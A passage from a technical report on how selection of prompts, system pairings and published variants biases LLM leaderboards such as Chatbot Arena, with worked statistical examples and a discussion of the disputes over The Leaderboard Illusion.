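With more than two systems, the weights must also reflect how often each pair disagrees. In the earlier example with systems $i$, $j$ and $k$, the three pairs had 500, 450 and 100 contested questions. If the judge sees 50 random contested questions per pair, each question should count 10, 9 or 2 times, depending on the pair. With the ties filled in as before, this restores the correct order on average.

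Evaluators who want to find rare, severe errors can still include the largest disagreements. In the third design in the table, the 35 largest disagreements count once each, and each of the 35 random questions stands for about 30 others. The estimate is less precise than with random contested questions alone, but the test also shows where the systems differ most. In the competition between ten reward models, replacing five of the ten items per pair with random contested ones would have kept the total at 450 judgments and given each model 45 comparisons on random contested items. That is enough to estimate its share of wins on typical disagreements to within about 7 points.

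For open-ended tasks, the evaluator must draw the random share of prompts from the whole pool, because two similar responses may not tie. The evaluator can then estimate the ranking on typical prompts from that share alone, and compare it with the ranking on the selected prompts to see how much selection changed the ranking.

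## Selection on public leaderboards

On a public leaderboard, several parties control what enters the comparison. At Arena, the platform chooses which systems to pair, visitors write the prompts, and developers decide which versions to enter and which to release.

### How Arena chooses the pairs

In its first months, Arena concentrated votes on systems of similar strength. By January 2024, GPT-4-Turbo had met Claude 2.1 3,053 times and the much weaker Llama 2 7B only 106 times. *Chatbot Arena* describes a more systematic rule, which chooses each new pair in four steps:

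1. For every pair $a$, take the number of votes so far, $n_a$, and the estimated variance of its results, $\hat\Sigma_a$.
2. Compute the pair's current standard error, $\sqrt{\hat\Sigma_a/n_a}$.
3. Compute what the standard error would be with one more vote.
4. Draw the next pair with probability proportional to the difference:

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}}$$

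The difference shrinks quickly as votes accumulate. If three pairs have the same variance and 100, 400 and 400 votes, the first has an 80% chance of being chosen next and the others 10% each. The rule therefore mostly evens out the number of votes per pair, which explains why unweighted votes did well under it in the simulations by Sargent and colleagues.

In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the pairs' win rates to a given precision. It needed only 5% more to estimate the Bradley-Terry scores, which determine the ranking, probably because two systems' results against other systems also inform the fit.

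*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) recorded how often each system appeared on Arena between January and March 2025. Systems from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, compared with at most 3.3% for those from the small company Reka. Arena answered that it shows the best systems more often because visitors prefer them. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena typically samples public systems uniformly but gives more battles to new and leading ones. It reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public systems, so unreleased systems may take part in as many as 80%.

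According to the same policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena sets the sampling probabilities. The 2024 method divided each vote by the probability that its pair would be shown. Since July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the fit has weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. With the early counts above, a vote between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 7B would count about 29 times as much as one between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Giving a few votes so much weight widened the confidence intervals, and Arena warned that more systems would be tied as a result.

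The claim of unbiasedness is too broad. A system released in 2026 cannot be compared directly with one that Arena retired in 2024, and no weighting can supply the missing votes. The fit has to estimate that result through other opponents, which is reasonable if the Bradley-Terry model is roughly right. Bakshi and colleagues found a small misfit between related models, which suggests that Bradley-Terry is often roughly right, but they did not compare systems from different periods. The prompts are a bigger problem, because weighting the pairs does not correct them.

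### Visitors choose the prompts

*Chatbot Arena* says that most visitors to its website are probably hobbyists and researchers, and that prompts from a chat website may not reflect how people use language models at work. The prompts are varied. Grouping them by topic produced 600 clusters, the largest containing about 1% of the prompts. But results depend heavily on the topic. With 30 prompts per topic and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% of the time on film recommendations. Those figures correspond to leads of 585 and 23 Elo points.

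The mix of prompts also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-to-one chats that it had converted into battles. These prompts lean towards coding, instruction following and longer, harder requests. Arena found that the new votes favoured the response on the left and systems from the company whose system had answered earlier in the chat, so it added terms to its scoring model to correct for both biases. These terms don't adjust for the change in the mix of prompts. Arena also discards a battle if the visitor skips the vote, so the new votes contain no ties, which can widen the gaps between scores.

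A change in the mix of prompts affects retired systems differently from those still receiving votes. In the earlier example, A beats B on 80% of coding prompts and 40% of the rest. If Arena retires A while 10% of prompts are about coding, A stays 42 points behind B. If coding later grows to half of all prompts, new votes would put A 70 points ahead, but A no longer receives any. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case with four systems and two kinds of task. Retiring one system halfway through changed the order of the others as well.

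Arena faced this question in 2023. It had retired a version of GPT-4 rated at 1201 points, and the replacement was rated at 1152. Arena thought its visitors might have changed in the meantime, so it brought the old version back and collected about 1,000 new votes. The old version still did well. This is a good, easy check, but it only works if the developer still offers the old system. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public systems had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, while Arena's official list of retired systems had 47.

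### Developers choose which version to publish

Arena lets developers test unreleased systems under anonymous labels. It gives them the results privately and lists only systems that the public can use. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own systems on Arena. The paper's conference abstract says that the provider with 27 variants then published one that took second place. On his blog, Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was customised to please human judges. Arena then added the downloadable version separately.

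Publishing only the best of several variants is a selection of systems rather than items, and it inflates scores even if every prompt is sampled fairly. Suppose a developer enters identical copies of one system, and each copy receives 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents with known scores. Each copy's score then has a standard error of 11 Elo points. The developer publishes the copy with the highest score, and the votes it has already received still count toward its score.

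| Identical copies | Expected inflation at the time of choice (Elo) | After 1,000 fresh votes | After 9,000 fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 17 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 27 | 22 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 12 | 2.5 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other systems ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score.

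The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for ten variants in a summary but about 50 points for 20 variants in the text. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen freely. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation behind the table gives almost 12 points for 50 identical copies if 2,000 of the 3,000 votes come before one is chosen, so LMArena's figure is plausible for identical copies.

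Real variants differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant again gets 1,000 votes. On average, the top scorer will appear 46 points better than a typical variant. About 11 of those points are luck, which new votes will remove, and 35 are real. LMArena regards the real part as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best system. But "best" here means the system Arena's visitors like most on their own prompts. Developers who choose among many variants this way will tend to publish those that suit Arena, whether or not they are better elsewhere. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine systems between them.

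A dispute over who receives Arena data was mostly about which systems count as open. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's systems had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source systems and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The lower figure left out systems such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data and code are not fully public. Singh and colleagues report 29.7% for those systems and 8.9% for fully open ones. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure.

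Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit private testing, for instance to three variants at a time. Arena did neither. Its current policy allows any developer to test several variants, within the platform's capacity, and to withdraw them. Arena now keeps a public list of retired systems, and since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested system's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. It first proposed a threshold of 2,000 votes, but the policy gives no number. The label warns readers about the inflation but doesn't remove it. Counting only votes cast after the developer chose which variant to release would immediately remove the inflation due to luck, but the score's confidence interval would be wider for the first weeks.

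### How many votes hold up the top rank

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, cite evidence that dishonest voters can also change Arena's top ranks by planting a few hundred votes. They study how much a ranking depends on a few votes even if everyone is honest. They estimate how far each vote moves the gap between two systems, remove the votes that most support the current order, and refit the model to check whether the order changes. Refitting confirms every reversal they report, though the search may miss others. Removing 0.003% of the votes, about two of 57,000, changed the top system on Arena.

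*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* extends the method to adding and reversing votes. The table gives the number of targeted changes that replaced the top-ranked system or team. The search stopped at 5% of the votes.

| Data | Votes or games | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (text) | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena (images) | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | None found |
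| Arena (web development) | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | None found |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 | 55 |

These numbers are less alarming than they look. Suppose two systems each have 2,000 votes and have won about half. Removing one win lowers a system's score by 0.17 points, so removing six of the leader's wins erases a one-point lead. But the standard error of that lead is 11 points, so readers can already see from the confidence intervals that the order is uncertain.

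The share of votes that must be removed to erase a lead is also a poor measure of the evidence for that lead, because the share shrinks as the number of votes grows, even when the evidence is equally strong. Erasing a lead of two standard errors takes about 127 removals, or 3.2% of the total, when each system has 2,000 votes, and about 1,270 removals, or 0.3%, when each has 200,000.

The perturbation study also included a stricter test, in which the lower system had to overtake the higher one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but was still possible within the 5% limit on several data sets. The overall ranking was much more stable than the top rank. After 30 targeted reversals of Arena votes, the new ranking correlated with the old one at about 0.985 (Kendall's τ), and 30 random reversals barely changed the ranking.

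Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was harder to change because it uses expert judges and carefully written prompts. A simpler explanation is that it compares few systems. One system took part in 30% of all its comparisons, a share that a typical system in a field of 50 could not reach. With fewer systems, the top two are likely to be further apart. Removing 13 comparisons was enough to change MT-Bench's order at the boundary between second and third place.

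Removing a whole system had a larger effect. When the perturbation study deleted the most influential system from the Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, 28 others changed rank and one moved ten places. The study presents this as a risk of retiring systems, but the risk is smaller on Arena because, according to its changelog, votes involving retired systems stay in the calculation. The result is more relevant to anyone building a new leaderboard from a subset of the systems.

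### What Arena's rank spread tells a reader

Arena's rank spread runs from a system's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of systems whose intervals lie entirely above that system's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other systems whose intervals reach above the bottom of that system's interval.

When LMArena published its ranking code, it printed the top ten from a July 2025 data set. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an interval of 1118 to 1131, and an earlier preview of the same model came second with an interval of 1082 to 1114. No other interval reaches 1118, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's best and worst ranks are both first. The preview's best rank is second, because only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies entirely above its own. Its worst rank among these ten is sixth, because five of the other nine intervals, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's, reach above 1082.

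In October 2026, the top system on Arena's mathematics board had a rank spread of 1 to 29, meaning that the intervals of 28 other systems overlapped its own. Sargent and colleagues also report that the spreads of the top five systems contained 27 ranks on average. A reader could not use that board to choose among the leading systems. The spread is a conservative measure, though, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the direct evidence for a difference is good. The spreads may be wide because a board for one subject has fewer votes than the overall one, or because strong systems are close together in mathematics. Whatever the reason, the votes on such a board don't support announcing a leader.

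### When users disagree

More votes would narrow those spreads, but they would not help if different groups of users prefer different systems. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) argues that such differences are the main problem with Arena's overall ranking. The paper analyses about 89,000 votes on 52 language models in 116 languages. When it fits separate rankings by language or language family, the gaps between systems are much larger than in the overall ranking. The overall top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average across language families, and Grok-4 fell to last place for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

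The argument is sound in principle, since pooling groups with opposite preferences hides both preferences. The size of the effect is harder to judge. Moondra and colleagues report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another voter chose the opposite way on the same pair of systems. But the same figure would arise without any disagreement between groups if every voter had a 64% chance of preferring A to B. The 36% of votes for B would cancel an equal number for A, for a total of 72%.

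Small groups also produce large gaps by chance. The comparison includes groups with as few as 50 votes, which is too few to link all 52 systems, since that takes at least 51 different pairings. Where links are missing or results are one-sided, the size of the gaps depends on the fitting program, as the earlier discussion of penalties showed. But Moondra and colleagues found larger gaps for language groups than for random groups of votes, which is better evidence that language matters.

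Their proposed remedy is a small portfolio of rankings. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winner a high enough probability, and a portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. Five rankings covered 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. But this measure favors portfolios, because one ranking with wide gaps and its exact reverse would together cover nearly every decisive vote, even if all the votes were coin tosses. A better measure is how well a ranking for, say, Russian prompts predicts new votes on Russian prompts. Russian speakers should use that ranking if it predicts those votes better than the overall ranking does.

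### Boards built to separate systems

Voting is slow, so some leaderboards have a language model judge responses to a fixed set of prompts. Their builders often look for prompts that separate systems well. One measure of this is the share of pairs of systems whose confidence intervals do not overlap.

*Chatbot Arena* describes an early version of this selection, in which the team picked challenging prompts from the topic clusters and scored the responses with GPT-4. The gap between the best open and proprietary systems was larger than on MT-Bench, which the team took as a sign that the prompts were good. Arena-Hard, a later benchmark from the same group, has 500 visitor prompts chosen for qualities such as complexity, domain knowledge and the need for problem-solving. In November 2025 Arena added an Expert board, which uses human votes but only on the 5.5% of prompts with the most depth and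 specificity. Arena says these prompts produce "sharper separations between models".

High separability is a form of reliability. It means that a test can tell systems apart with few judgments, but it doesn't show that the resulting order is right for the full item population. Suppose that A beats B on 53% of everyday prompts, which make up 90% of the population, and on 30% of the remaining, hard prompts. Across all prompts, A wins 50.7% of the time, a lead of 5 Elo points that is too small to detect with 500 random votes. On 500 hard prompts, B wins about 70% of the time and leads by 147 points, almost nine standard errors. A test builder who wants separability would therefore choose the hard prompts and publish the opposite order with great confidence. That order would be right for someone who mostly has hard problems, but it would be a mistake to present it as the order for prompts in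 general.

The judge can also produce separation between systems. A judge that always prefers the longer response would clearly separate systems that differ in length, but would rank them only by length. Since July 2026, Arena has also run AutoEvals, which according to Arena's *Product Changelog* ranks systems with reward models based on its users' votes. A reward model can judge as many responses as the evaluator can generate, so the intervals could become very narrow without any new evidence about what people prefer.

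The effect of selecting prompts depends on whether builders select them by content or by results. A content rule, such as "prompts that require problem-solving", changes the item population in a way readers can understand and does not depend on which system wins. If builders instead keep the prompts on which certain reference systems differed most, some of those differences will be due to luck, so the gaps will shrink on a second attempt, as with the best of several variants. Such a rule may also favour one system's strengths over another's, which is the same problem as with selecting the largest disagreements.

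Benchmark builders usually answer doubts about validity by comparing their rankings with Arena's. Arena-Hard's correlation with Arena was 98.6%, but this holds only for the systems in that comparison. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model with different amounts of Arena data and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, and the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5% and 65.9%, so the Arena data more than doubled the win rate without improving general knowledge. LMArena replied that this result is not evidence about Arena itself, where people vote on new prompts. The objection is fair, although 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the following month. The objection also weakens the case for using Arena-Hard as a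 substitute for Arena, because it implies that a developer could raise a system's Arena-Hard score without raising its Arena score.

### What a board would have to publish

Arena is more open than most leaderboards. It publishes its ranking code, some of its votes and a log of changes to its method, but readers need more information to judge the selection.

| Information | What a reader could check | Arena's practice in 2026 |
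|---|---|---|
| Each pair's chance of being shown at the time of each vote | Whether the weights are right, and which pairs could never meet | Describes the sampling policy in words |
| The mix of prompts over time, before and after filtering | Which item population the scores describe | Logs major changes and releases part of the data |
| How many variants a developer tested, with their scores | How much luck the published score may contain | Gives the results to the developer only |
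| Separate scores from votes before and after release | Whether the score holds up on fresh votes | Marks the score as preliminary |
| Results on all prompts beside those on selected ones | How far selection changes the order | Has both an overall board and an Expert board |

Arena's log is careful but has gaps. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from July 1 onwards, and the entry gives no reason. Without the earlier votes, an outsider can't tell how much the change mattered.

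Most of these checks don't require publishing the text of prompts, which can contain personal details and which developers could train on. If the platform published, for each vote, the date, the two systems, the result, the type of prompt and the pair's chance of being shown, outsiders could refit the ranking for their own mix of prompts, leave out votes from before a release, and see which systems were never compared. The platform would also have to disclose the number of private variants, since votes on published systems can't show how many others a developer withdrew.
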